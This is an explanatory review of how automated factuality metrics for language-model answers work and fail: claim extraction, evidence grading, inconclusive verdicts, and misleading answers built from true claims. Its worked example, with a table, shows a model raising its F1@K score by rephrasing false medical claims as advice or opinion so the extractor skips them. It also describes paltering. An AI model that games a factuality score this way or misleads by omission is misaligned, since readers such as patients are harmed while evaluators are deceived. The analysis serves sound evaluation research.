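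Extracting too few claims can also cause problems. DyDecomp, a method that uses the grader's confidence to learn when to split a text, produced fewer than two claims per answer on a set of long answers from Microsoft Copilot. With its own grader, it identified only 8 percent of the answers that human annotators had marked as unsupported, while DAD, with a different grader, identified 50 percent. The different graders may explain part of the gap, but the broad claims probably contributed too, because searching for evidence on a broad claim from a mostly accurate answer is likely to return support for the accurate parts. When Magomere and colleagues trained their own extractor only to help the grader reach the right verdict, it also began to produce fewer and broader claims, and the grader's verdicts became less accurate on a set of answers unlike those in the training data.

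### How the list becomes a score

Three formulas turn a grader's verdicts on the claims into a score. T is the number of extracted claims, S is the number the grader marks as supported, and K is the target number of supported claims in an answer.

- Precision: P = S / T
- Recall: R = min(1, S / K)
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if no claims are supported

Precision alone would favour very short answers, because a model could write one safe sentence and score 100 percent. Recall is meant to prevent this. It normally means the share of all relevant facts that an answer includes, but nobody can list every relevant fact for an open question, so recall is measured against a set number of supported claims, K. An answer with at least K supported claims gets full recall, whatever the claims are about.

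VeriScore sets K for each kind of prompt at the median number of claims extracted from the answers of all the models in the comparison. A model's score therefore depends partly on which other models the researchers included. Amatya and colleagues rescored one model's biographies with values of K taken from different groups of models, keeping the biographies and the verdicts on their claims the same. F1@K was 0.44 with K at 5, 0.37 at 20 and 0.33 at 29.

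The formulas also show a possible drawback of VeriScore's fairness to opinions and advice. Suppose VeriScore extracts 30 claims from an answer, of which 24 are supported and six are false, and K is 20. Precision is 24/30, or 0.80. Recall is 1, because the number of supported claims exceeds K. F1@20 is therefore 2 × 0.80 × 1 / 1.80, or 0.89.

The developer now wants a higher score. The best way to get one would be to correct the six false claims, and deleting them would also be an improvement. But the model could instead rephrase them in forms that the extractor skips. In the cavrelin reply, that might look like this:

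- "Lindqvist (2019) showed that it is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets" becomes the advice "Carry on with your blood-pressure tablets as normal."
- "It prevents attacks in adults of every age" becomes the opinion "I think it's just as good a choice at 70 as at 40."
- "Emergency visits have fallen because more people are taking it" becomes the hypothetical "Without cavrelin, emergency departments would probably be much busier."

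If the extractor follows its instructions, it skips all of these. The table shows the effect of treating all six false claims the same way.

| What happens to the six false claims | T | S | Precision | F1@20 | False messages left in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 6 |
| The model corrects them | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The model deletes them | 24 | 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
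| The model rephrases them | 24 | 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6 |

The last three answers all get a perfect score, but the patient who reads the rephrased one still takes the drug with blood-pressure tablets. Rephrasing is sometimes appropriate, because a model should indicate uncertainty when it has it, and "I think" may prompt a careful reader to check. But the score is the same whether the model is expressing real uncertainty or only stating a falsehood more softly.

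Recall partly limits the gain from rephrasing false claims so that they are not extracted. For an answer with fewer than K supported claims, F1@K simplifies to 2S / (T + K). With K = 20, an answer with 18 extracted claims (T), 12 of them supported (S), scores 24/38, or 0.63. Rephrasing the six false claims raises the score to 24/32, or 0.75, while correcting them raises it to 36/38, or 0.95. Correction raises the score more because each corrected claim counts towards the target of 20, but rephrasing still scores higher than leaving the false claims as they are.

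A model also can't rephrase everything to avoid extraction, because Amatya and colleagues give an answer a precision of zero if the extractor finds no claims in it. One model in their study had learned to reply in a word or so. Its precision on a set of general questions was 0.10 under this rule, and 0.78 when they left out the answers with no claims. To score well, a misleading answer needs enough supported claims alongside the falsehoods that the extractor skips. That isn't hard for a model that writes long answers, since the supported claims don't have to be important.

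Penalizing all unverifiable content would remove the reward for rephrasing, but models would again lose points for analogies and sensible advice, which is the problem Song and colleagues set out to solve. A better compromise might be to report how much of each answer the extractor skipped. If a new model version had higher precision but many more skipped sentences, readers would at least know that part of the gain could come from a change in phrasing.

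### How consistent the lists are

The list of claims extracted from the same answer can vary between runs and between extractors. Amatya and colleagues found that two runs of VeriScore produced identical lists for fewer than half of the answers. Song and colleagues trained a smaller, free model to imitate GPT-4's extraction, and the two models' outputs matched exactly in only 43.7 percent of 300 pairs, although much of the wording overlapped.

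Extraction looked far more reliable in another study. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract 410 claims from 15 answers. Two of the researchers checked the claims by hand and judged that 409 accurately reflected the answers. Thirteen could not be understood without the surrounding text, and only three claims in the answers were missing from the extracted lists.

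These results are compatible, partly because an exact match between two long lists is a very strict test. The lists that Bouchard and colleagues checked had about 27 claims each. If each claim independently had a 97.5 percent chance of coming out the same way in a second run, the chance of all 27 doing so would be 0.975 to the power of 27, or about 50 percent. Many of the differences may also be harmless. "The starting dose of cavrelin is 50 mg" and "Cavrelin's usual starting dose is 50 mg a day" are worded differently, but a person checking them by hand would accept either.

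The two studies also used different kinds of extractor. Bouchard and colleagues' extractor listed all the claims in an answer, while VeriScore's has to pick out the verifiable ones and could easily classify a borderline sentence differently on a second run. The hand check probably included few such sentences, because the answers were biographies and factual accounts of subjects such as chemical elements and mountains. A check of answers to "Is cavrelin worth trying?" might give worse results.

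Two lists of claims can carry the same information but produce different scores. Suppose an answer has eight supported claims and one false sentence. If the extractor turns the false sentence into one claim, precision is 8/9, or 0.89. If it splits the sentence into three unsupported claims, precision is 8/11, or 0.73. Over many answers, such differences partly cancel out. When Amatya and colleagues used SAFE to score the same model twice on 64 prompts, the two results differed by 1.5 points out of 100. That small difference reflects variation in searching and grading as well as extraction, but some improvements developers hope to detect are not much larger.

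Occasionally an extracted claim is stronger than the original. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) gives the example of a source reporting that melatonin reduced the side effects of chemotherapy in "some studies". The extracted claim stated a general association instead. Two experts who checked 46 claims found such failures to be rare. An extractor could presumably also make the opposite mistake and tone down an exaggerated claim until the evidence supported it.

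Some extracted items are not claims. In a study by Amatya and colleagues, two researchers independently examined 300 items that VeriScore had extracted, and both judged that 24 of them were not claims. For example, the extractor had listed bare song titles from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, and the grader had marked them as supported. The 300 items were not a random sample, so the overall share may be higher or lower than 8 percent.

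Neither repeated runs nor a hand check like Bouchard and colleagues' would reveal falsehoods that were left out because the instructions exclude them. An extractor that skips advice every time is consistent, even if the advice rests on a false claim about blood-pressure tablets. In their study, the extractor listed the claims, and a separate step then removed the subjective ones before scoring. A false statement phrased as an opinion could therefore pass the hand check as a faithfully extracted claim but be removed before grading.

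## False impressions built from true claims

Even a complete list of claims leaves out some of what an answer conveys. Factual precision stays the same if the claims are reordered, and it hardly changes if the answer omits a true claim or puts a crucial one among twenty trivial ones.

Suppose a patient moved house, noticed that their migraines had eased, and started taking cavrelin a month later. A chatbot summarizes the case as "The patient started taking cavrelin and moved house. The migraines eased." Each of the three events happened, so a grader that checks them separately marks them all as supported, but most readers will credit the drug.

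The side-effect figure in the cavrelin reply misleads by omission. Suppose 1,000 people entered the largest trial. The investigators removed 150 who tolerated the drug badly in the first four weeks, and 17 of the remaining 850 stopped later because of side effects. The figure of 2 in 100 is correct for the 850, but 167 of the 1,000 who started came off the drug, or about 17 in 100.

### True events in a misleading order

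In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested whether graders notice a false story made of true events. Their benchmark, MontageLie, starts from 1,303 source texts, about half TV series transcripts and half literary texts, each with a correct summary. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each summary into a chronological list of events. The researchers shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new summary one event at a time, presenting the events as if they had happened in the shuffled order.

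In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, the couple break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The rearranged summary puts Amy going out with John first, so it seems to have provoked the violence. Two people checked 200 of the rearranged summaries and judged that nearly all kept the events intact but changed the meaning.

The four levels of difficulty depend on how many pairs of events are in the wrong order. Five events make ten pairs. Reversing the whole list misorders all ten, which is easy to notice, while swapping two neighbouring events misorders only one.

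The table gives each method's AUC-ROC score, the percent chance that the method rates a random correct summary above a random rearranged one. Guessing scores 50. All three methods used GPT-4o-mini.

| Difficulty | Pairs in the wrong order | FActScore | Judging the whole text | DoveScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80–90% | 50.85 | 68.77 | 69.06 |
| Medium | 55–65% | 51.06 | 66.39 | 68.27 |
| Hard | 30–40% | 50.24 | 63.17 | 65.80 |
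| Extreme | 5–15% | 49.65 | 58.57 | 57.87 |
| Average | | 50.45 | 64.23 | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, although the same model reached 64.23 when given the whole summary. Most of that gap probably comes from splitting the text. A more capable grader would not help FActScore much, because even a perfect grader would mark every event as supported.

A stronger judge model would probably help with whole texts. The other judges in the study were Llama and Qwen models with at most 70 billion parameters, and none beat GPT-4o-mini on average. Within the Qwen family, the average score rose from 50.90 for the smallest model to 63.49 for the largest. Today's leading models are far stronger than any of these, but nobody appears to have published their scores on MontageLie. The low scores for whole-text judging are therefore weak evidence about what a current model would miss.

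DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' proposed remedy. It separates events from descriptions, such as the statement that octopuses have three hearts, and checks each against the source. It then sorts the confirmed events twice, by their order in the source and by their order in the summary. The score is

DoveScore = a × E × O + (1 − a) × D

E is the share of events that the source supports, D is the share of descriptions that it supports, and a is the share of extracted facts that are events. O is 1 minus the share of event pairs whose order differs between the two sorted lists.

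A summary with six events and four descriptions, all true, has a factual precision of 1.00 whatever order they appear in. If 6 of the 15 event pairs are in the wrong order, O is 0.60 and DoveScore falls to 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4, or 0.76. If only two neighbouring events are swapped, DoveScore is 0.96, even if the swap makes an effect look like a cause. This small penalty may be why DoveScore did slightly worse than whole-text judging at the extreme level.

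On average, DoveScore outperformed the best existing claim-level or sentence-level method by more than 8 points, but it outperformed whole-text judging with the same model by only 1 point. Its main advantage over whole-text judging is identifying the facts or the ordering that lowered the score. However, it needs a source text that establishes the true order of events, which a grader with ten search results per claim may not have. It also would not catch the side-effect figure, because nothing in that example is out of order.

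### When the main point is wrong or missing

Order matters most in stories, but in answers to questions a more common problem is that every claim has equal weight. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark called VITALERRORS in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. They had GPT-4o write paragraph-long answers to 6,733 queries from six existing datasets, then make two altered versions of each answer, one that left out the most important piece of information and one that falsified it.

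One query is about which tribe Geronimo belonged to. The first altered answer omits the opening sentence, which names the Apache, but keeps the rest, which describes his reputation and military resistance. The second changes "Apache" to "Sioux" in the opening sentence.

Besides running FActScore, Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the query. They also had it compile a list of reference facts from source documents and mark the vital ones, so that they could measure what an answer left out. These are the results for queries with a single right answer, in percent:

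| Measure | Unaltered | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims supported (FActScore) | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Vital claims supported | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| Vital reference facts covered | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Answers missing a vital reference fact | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |

Removing the answer to the question left FActScore almost unchanged, and falsifying it lowered the score by 6 points. The drop was small because the unaltered responses contained about 22 claims on average, so one false claim lowers precision by only 4 or 5 points.

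Wanner and colleagues recommend flagging any answer in which a vital claim lacks support. This catches nearly 90 percent of the falsified answers, but it also flags 45 percent of the unaltered ones. Some of those flags may be correct, since GPT-4o makes mistakes too, but the study does not establish how many. Omissions are harder to detect. Removing the key fact raised the share of answers flagged for missing a vital fact only from 54 to 68 percent. For open-ended requests such as biographies, in which it is often unclear which facts are vital, the share rose from 87 to 91 percent, which does little to help tell good answers from bad.

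Someone who asks for a tribe and gets none will probably notice, but a patient who reads that 2 in 100 people stopped taking cavrelin has no reason to ask about the first four weeks of the trial. Checking the answer against a list of vital facts would reveal that omission only if the list included the early removals.

### Putting causes and conditions back

Another approach is to repair the list of claims before grading it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, first examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from chatbot answers. About 13 percent were incomplete, and half of those were missing a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20 to 50 percent or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE's claim included the fall in price without the condition. SAFE also missed, on average, about one causal or temporal link between statements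 in each answer.

Their method, VeriFact, runs SAFE's extraction and then uses three language models to look for such losses. If any of the three detects a problem, a model rewrites the claim with its missing context or adds a new claim that states the lost link. For the cavrelin reply, it could add the claim that emergency visits fell because more people were taking the drug, which a grader would then have to check. On a set of answers chosen because they had many of these problems, VeriFact reduced the share of incomplete claims from 57 percent with SAFE to 23 percent, and missing links per answer from 1.22 to 0.76.

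When human annotators added the missing context to incomplete claims, the verdict changed for about a quarter of them. Far fewer claims were supported afterwards and many more were contradicted, so the omissions had made the answers look more accurate than they were. The answers were selected for their problems, so the effect on typical answers is probably smaller.

Liu and colleagues also built FactRBench, a set of 1,096 real questions, to measure recall. They compiled reference facts for each question and counted how many an answer included, whereas F1@K sets a target number of supported claims. For 447 questions from Reddit, the facts came from popular human answers. For the other 649, they came from four leading models' answers, after VeriFact had checked them.

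High precision did not guarantee high recall. When asked why English was not the official language of the United States, one Llama model replied that the country had no official language at the federal level, although English was the most widely spoken. The reply had a precision of 100 percent but a recall of 34 percent because it gave no reasons. GPT-4o had a precision of 81 percent and a recall of only 17 percent on the Reddit questions. Its answers were not necessarily misleading, because several people answering the same question will mention many things that a good short answer can leave out. Low recall only identifies answers that may be missing something important.

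*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) argues that choosing reference facts makes the score more subjective, and measures only precision. Its extractor attaches causes, times and conditions to a claim as "qualifiers", each of which counts towards the score. It would split the sentence about emergency visits into a supported unit (visits fell) and an unsupported one (the cause). In tests on 157 biographies, TriQua's scores were closer to human scores than VeriScore's were, but only by about 1 point out of 100 with the main model. The human scores were the share of separate atomic facts that were supported, so the comparison could not show whether TriQua is better at catching false causal links.

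### Conclusions broader than the research

MontageLie and VITALERRORS contain errors that researchers planted. To see how often models mislead without such help, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarized. They looked for three changes:

- a result about a specific group becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective";
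- a past-tense result ("was associated with") moves into the present tense;
- a description of results becomes a recommendation.

In one trial, the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at two specific doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as an "effective and safe treatment option" for that group, leaving out the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

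Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The share was 26 to 73 percentage points higher in summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models stayed much closer to the originals. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. In a separate comparison on full medical articles, the odds were nearly five times as high for summaries by models as for those by human experts.

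These figures measure changes in wording. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified, and Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that many may have been. Abstracts are unusually cautious, while readers expect a summary to explain what a result means, as researchers do in their discussion sections. This argument is fair for changes of tense, which are often harmless, but less persuasive for dulaglutide, since a doctor needs to know the dose and how long the benefit lasted. Grawitch also tried the study's prompts on the study itself with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same changes did not reliably appear. That was an informal test on one paper, but it is a reason not to apply the 2025 rates to newer models.

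*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested current models on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and excluded those papers from the models' searches so that the questions would still appear open. When GPT-6-Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98 percent of the questions to be unstudied. When it responded to a researcher's ordinary request, it stated this plainly in only 8 percent of cases. Most of the other answers described the question as open but presented earlier work as having done most of the research.

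All six leading systems in the study had such a gap, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points. In a wider test of 22 models given the same papers, the more capable models judged the questions more accurately but did not give clearer answers, and their gaps tended to be larger.

Some of these answers contained false claims as well as misleading emphasis. The models said 43 times that a cited paper answered all or nearly all of a question, and 34 of those claims were overstated. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. Zyskind then used a template that put the model's own yes-or-no judgment first and described the closest paper according to the separate check. With this template, the share of Astra's answers that plainly called the question open rose from 8 to 95 percent. The model already had the information it needed, and the false impression came from how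 it wrote the answer.

It is less certain how much the original answers would mislead people. Zyskind used other AI models as readers. These models recommended explaining what was new about a project after reading 84 percent of the unclear answers and 23 percent of the plain ones, but they seldom concluded that someone had already done the work.

### Whether a misleading impression is an error

On a narrow view, an answer contains a factual error only if it states something false. Readers bring their own assumptions, and a model cannot be responsible for all of them. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" differently, so a grader would have to decide whose interpretation counts. Every answer also leaves something out, so if any omission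 could count as an error, a developer could reasonably dispute almost every verdict.

The opposing argument is that people use more than logic to interpret a sentence. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) makes this point about systems that test whether a conclusion follows from verified premises. If the drug cavrelin causes drowsiness, it logically follows that cavrelin "causes drowsiness or liver failure". The second statement is true but would frighten a patient for no reason. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity*, accept this as a limit on logical methods and note that professional fact-checkers' work already includes detecting claims that are technically true but misleading.

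Even on the narrow view, an extractor fails if it drops the word "because" or the "if" in the sentence about gold, since both are part of what an answer states. Dropping the order of events is arguably also a failure for most MontageLie summaries, because a story that presents one event as following another states their order. A narrow metric should therefore restore causes, conditions and sequence before grading, as VeriFact and DoveScore are designed to do. It would still mark the figure of 2 in 100 as true, so its publishers should describe the result as a rate of false statements, not as a measure of how well readers are informed.

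On the broad view, the metric has to compare what a reader concludes with what the evidence supports. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public discourse, defines misleadingness as the gap between the two, whether or not the individual statements are true. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) shows how annotators can apply such a standard to company reports. They read a whole passage alongside evidence from enforcement cases, decide whether the passage would give investors a distorted impression, and record why. For example, a report might attribute a rise in revenue to customer demand and omit that the company had recorded sales too early.

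An evaluator could show people the reply about cavrelin and ask how many of every 100 who start the drug stop because of side effects. If most say 2 and the trial report supports 17, the reply has misled them on a point that matters to their decision. This method is much more expensive than checking claims, and someone must already suspect the problem to ask the right question. It also measures the share of replies that leave readers with a false belief, which can't be added to a count of false claims.

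Publishing the count of false statements and the measure of readers' false impressions separately seems better than combining them or choosing one. If they were combined, disagreements about readers' impressions could cast doubt on the count of false statements. If only that count were published, a model that replaced false statements with misleading true ones would appear to have improved. Training on human approval can increase this use of true statements to mislead, which is called paltering.

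## How claims without decisive evidence are scored

After the extractor lists a claim, a grader needs evidence to count it for or against the answer. The evidence is often inconclusive, so the evaluation needs a rule for scoring such claims. Most scoring methods count them as errors, although many are true.

### From a claim to a verdict

Suppose VeriScore has extracted "Cavrelin's usual starting dose is 50 mg a day" from the chatbot's reply. It enters that sentence into Google as a search query and keeps up to ten results. For each one it records the title, the link and the snippet, which is the short extract Google shows under the title. A judge model reads the claim and the results, without opening any of the pages, and gives a verdict. Song and colleagues define three verdicts:

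- *Supported:* the results support every part of the claim and contradict none of it.
- *Contradicted:* the results contradict at least one part, and none of them supports that part.
- *Inconclusive:* for at least one part, the results contain no evidence or contain evidence on both sides.

The claim about the dose is false because the official label gives 25 mg, but the judge could give it any of the three verdicts. If a snippet shows the right line of the label, the judge can mark the claim contradicted. If the snippet breaks off before the dose, the verdict is inconclusive. If the closest match is a trial in which patients "took 50 mg of cavrelin daily" after starting on a lower dose, a careless judge may mark the claim supported.

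True claims can fail for the same reason. One claim in Song and colleagues' study was that Google Angular, a toolkit for building web applications, supports a programming technique called dependency injection. The claim was inconclusive because the snippets didn't show that Google maintains Angular, although a notice at the bottom of one of the web pages confirmed that it does.

Loose matches can mislead people too. One of Song and colleagues' annotators accepted the claim that Luis Guillermo Rivera had written literary criticism because of a snippet about a different man, the Venezuelan critic Guillermo Sucre. The claim may be true, but the snippet is not evidence for it, and a judge model that made the same mistake would accept the claim whether or not it was true.

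*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of plainly false claims that an automatic checker, Factcheck-GPT, accepted. In one, a chatbot described prompt engineering, the practice of wording instructions to a model, as a software platform, and Factcheck-GPT marked the claim as supported. This may have happened because Factcheck-GPT relies on the judge model's own memory when a search finds nothing.

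### What 320 hand-checked claims showed

To find out how often each verdict occurs, Song and colleagues had three annotators check 320 claims from model answers against the search results.

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 3% |
| Inconclusive: no evidence on some part | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive: evidence on both sides | 7 | 2% |

All three annotators checked the same 50 claims and gave identical verdicts on 82 percent of them, so the large number of inconclusive claims seems to come more from the claims and the search results than from careless checking. Some claims were too vague to check, such as "Martha had passed away". Others included a detail that was missing from the search results. For example, the results suggested that Stanford University had once had a Persuasive Technology Lab, but none described the lab's aim as creating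 positive behaviour change.

Because the search results contradicted so few claims, Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single category, "unsupported", for the rest of their experiments. In this sample, the merged category would contain 144 claims, only nine of them contradicted. A reader who sees only the final score can't tell a model that contradicts the evidence from one that writes about things the search did not cover. Even if every supported claim was true, the share of false claims could be from 3 to 45 percent.

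A good argument for the merger is that there is rarely a web page refuting an invented detail. If a model fabricates a 2021 trial of cavrelin by Hartmann and Osei, a search will usually return nothing relevant, so the claim will be inconclusive. If a score ignored inconclusive claims, a model could invent facts about obscure subjects without penalty.

More searching does not easily separate fabricated claims from true ones. Song and colleagues picked 15 inconclusive claims at random and investigated them by hand. Two were too vague to check. Reading the full web page confirmed one, the claim about Angular. Further searches on the other 12 found weak evidence against one and left 11 unsettled. Fifteen claims are too few for a precise estimate, but the results suggest that many inconclusive claims would stay inconclusive even if the grader searched more thoroughly.

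### Reading whole pages

Longer evidence settles some claims. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *FaStfact* that the average snippet has about 24 words and the average full page about 7,000. Their method downloads the pages, selects the passages most relevant to the claim and gives those to the judge.

A full page can settle a claim that snippets leave undecided. One example is the false claim that the global smartphone market grew 27 percent a year from 2010 to 2015. The snippets contained growth figures for other periods, and the verdict was "not enough evidence". A full page had a table of annual sales, which rose from 297 million phones in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015. Growth was 59 percent in the first year and 14 percent in the last, and it averaged about 37 percent a year, so the claim is wrong even as an average.

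This better verdict would not change the answer's score. Wan and colleagues label refuted claims, conflicting evidence and insufficient evidence separately, but count all three as "non-supported" when they calculate the score. The smartphone claim therefore already counted against the answer when the judge had only snippets. Full pages affect the score mainly when they provide missing support for a true claim, such as the one about Angular, or show that a claim accepted on a loose match is false. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on what is openly available online, so the judge would still be unable to read a paywalled trial report.

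### When the judge has the evidence

A verdict can be inconclusive even when the search succeeds. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tracked the evidence for 293 claims from three fact-checking datasets, two based on Wikipedia and one on real-world claims. They first made the search easy by limiting it to small collections built from the evidence that human annotators had chosen. Their standard search gave the judge complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence.

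The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had labelled as true or false. In 33 of these cases, the judge had all the evidence it needed. It gave no true-or-false verdict in 15 of them, and in the other 18 an automatic check of its reply overruled its verdict.

One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge found the sentence that refuted this and correctly explained why the claim was false, but then gave the verdict "supported". The automatic check found no supporting passage for that verdict, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information".

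The judge was a small model with 9 billion parameters, and a leading model would presumably make fewer such mistakes. Ten other judges, from eight model families, also gave inconclusive verdicts on some claims and had their verdicts on others overruled. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with the full ones, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Finding evidence is therefore still a large part of the problem, but better search would not eliminate all unwarranted inconclusive verdicts.

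Judges also differ in how cautious they are. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested models on checking scientific claims. Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 often answered "Not Enough Evidence" when the evidence did settle the claim, while Mistral tended to make the opposite error. The study also paired each model with a simpler classifier, with "Not Enough Evidence" as the answer whenever the two disagreed. These pairs gave that answer for between 64 and 72 percent of the claims, although only about 50 percent of the claims lacked enough evidence.

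The choice of judge can more than double a measured error rate. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two automatic judges to check 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a tool that summarises discussions on the site. One judge marked 28.8 percent of the claims as unsupported and the other marked 11.0 percent. Only 8.7 percent were marked as unsupported by both. The study concludes that these measurements cannot identify the true rate. Comparisons between topics may be more dependable, since finance had the highest share of unsupported claims under both judges.

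### Keeping "undecidable" as a label

VERIFY, an evaluation method from Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, searches for evidence more thoroughly than VeriScore. A model writes a search query, reads the results and refines the query, for up to five rounds. It then labels each claim as supported, unsupported or, if it hasn't found decisive evidence, undecidable.

They use these labels in a "hallucination score" that gives an undecidable claim half the weight of an unsupported one:

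Hallucination score = (U + 0.5 × D) / √V

U, D and V are the numbers of unsupported, undecidable and verifiable claims in the answer. An answer with 25 verifiable claims, of which two are unsupported and four undecidable, scores (2 + 2) / 5, or 0.8.

The weight of one half comes from a manual check of 570 undecidable claims. Two annotators found that 57 percent were factual and 43 percent were not. In the study's main annotation, the alternative to "factual" also covered claims whose truth nobody could determine. If the same rule applied to this check, fewer than 43 percent were false. The factual share also varied by model, from 51 percent for the largest Llama model to 68 percent for GPT-4o. A single weight therefore penalizes GPT-4o too heavily relative to that Llama model.

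Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used the hallucination score to choose prompts for FactBench, but they rank models by factual precision, which an undecidable claim lowers as much as an unsupported one does. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had a smaller share of unsupported claims than the 70-billion version but mostly lower precision, because more of its claims were undecidable. The larger model used more subjective adjectives. For example, it called a guidebook to the Debian operating system "a solid foundation" for learning the basics, and VERIFY marked the claim as undecidable. The smaller model called the same book a guide to the basics, and VERIFY marked that claim as supported. Anyone who saw only the precision scores might conclude that the larger model made more factual errors.

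Publishing the share of claims with each label avoids this confusion, because readers can see why precision figures differ. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked claims from a sample of them. For subjects with a Wikipedia article, Wikipedia supported 68.4 percent of the claims, refuted 1.2 percent and left 30.5 percent unsettled. Precision is 68 percent if unsettled claims count as errors and about 98 percent if they are left out.

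Some of the unsettled claims may also be false, though, so the 1.2 percent is not the rate of false claims. A grader can be more definite when it has to search only one document, because nobody can search the whole web thoroughly enough to establish that something is absent. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking statements in reviews of scientific papers, marks a statement as "not supported" if the paper contradicts it or if the content it describes is demonstrably absent from the paper.

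### How much the score depends on the set-up

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a reproduction study that tested several of these choices on the same answers. The evidence source made the largest difference. They checked biographies against web search results, then used the same judge to check the same biographies against passages from each person's Wikipedia article. The untrained Llama model's average precision fell from 35 to 14 percent.

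The Wikipedia passages supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, while web search supported nearly every claim that Wikipedia did. Most of the claims supported only by web search were probably true details that the Wikipedia articles left out, but some may have been only loosely matched to the web results. Two versions of the model that had scored slightly below the untrained one on web evidence scored above it on Wikipedia evidence.

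The choice of judge also affected the grading of short answers. Amatya and colleagues used a different judge model to regrade answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Up to a third of the labels changed, but accuracy moved by only 2 to 6 points, so many of the changes must have offset one another or moved answers between "incorrect" and "not attempted". On SimpleQA, accuracy barely moved.

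Scoring an answer without claims as zero cut the precision of the model with one-word replies from 0.78 to 0.10, which implies that only about one in eight of its answers contained a claim. Neither figure describes the model well, because 0.78 leaves out most of its answers and 0.10 counts answers with nothing to check as if they were entirely false.

The two researchers who examined 300 extracted items also checked VeriScore's verdicts on them. Where the researchers agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97 percent of the claims it had accepted but only 65 percent of those it had rejected, so the evidence supported about a third of the rejected claims. If these rates applied to all the untrained model's biographies, a precision of 35 percent would become about 57 percent (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35). This is a rough illustration, because the sample also included other kinds of answers and the rates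 leave out claims on which the researchers disagreed.

The audit measured whether VeriScore's verdicts matched the evidence, not whether the claims were true. The researchers could use only the search results and counted "cannot tell" as unsupported. Rejecting a true claim would therefore count as correct if the results contained no evidence for it, and accepting a false claim could count as correct if a website repeated it. The 65 percent may well overstate how often rejected claims were false, and the 97 percent does not guarantee that accepted claims were true.

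Other tests have found the opposite bias. Wan and colleagues compared several methods with human annotations of 400 long answers, using a variant of F1@K. The human annotations gave a score of 0.79, while VeriScore gave 0.90 and SAFE 0.96. Their own method came closest, at 0.78, but the comparison favours it because the annotators started from its output and corrected it. The two results do not conflict, because Amatya and colleagues used different models and a different formula. But they show that adding a fixed number of points to VeriScore's results would not always correct them.

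### Why the errors need not cancel

A factuality score can therefore be wrong in both directions. True claims count as errors when they are hard to document, and falsehoods go uncounted when the extractor omits them or a loose match with the evidence makes them appear supported. These mistakes don't reliably cancel out, because they have different causes and vary in size from one answer to the next.

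Suppose three answers each contain 40 claims, of which 32 (80 percent) are true and 8 are false. The extractor lists all the true claims but skips some of the false ones, and the grader never accepts a false claim.

| Answer | False claims skipped | True claims with evidence | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly well-documented subject | 4 of 8 | 28 of 32 | 28/36 = 78% |
| Obscure subject | 4 of 8 | 16 of 32 | 16/36 = 44% |
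| Famous subject, errors mostly in vague explanations | 7 of 8 | 31 of 32 | 31/33 = 94% |

The three answers are equally truthful, but only the first gets a score close to the truth, because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. The second scores much too low and the third much too high. An average over many subjects can hide such differences. Wan and colleagues' method came within about 0.01 of the human score overall, but it scored biographies at 0.68 when the human score was 0.52, and open-ended questions at 0.77 when the human score was 0.89.

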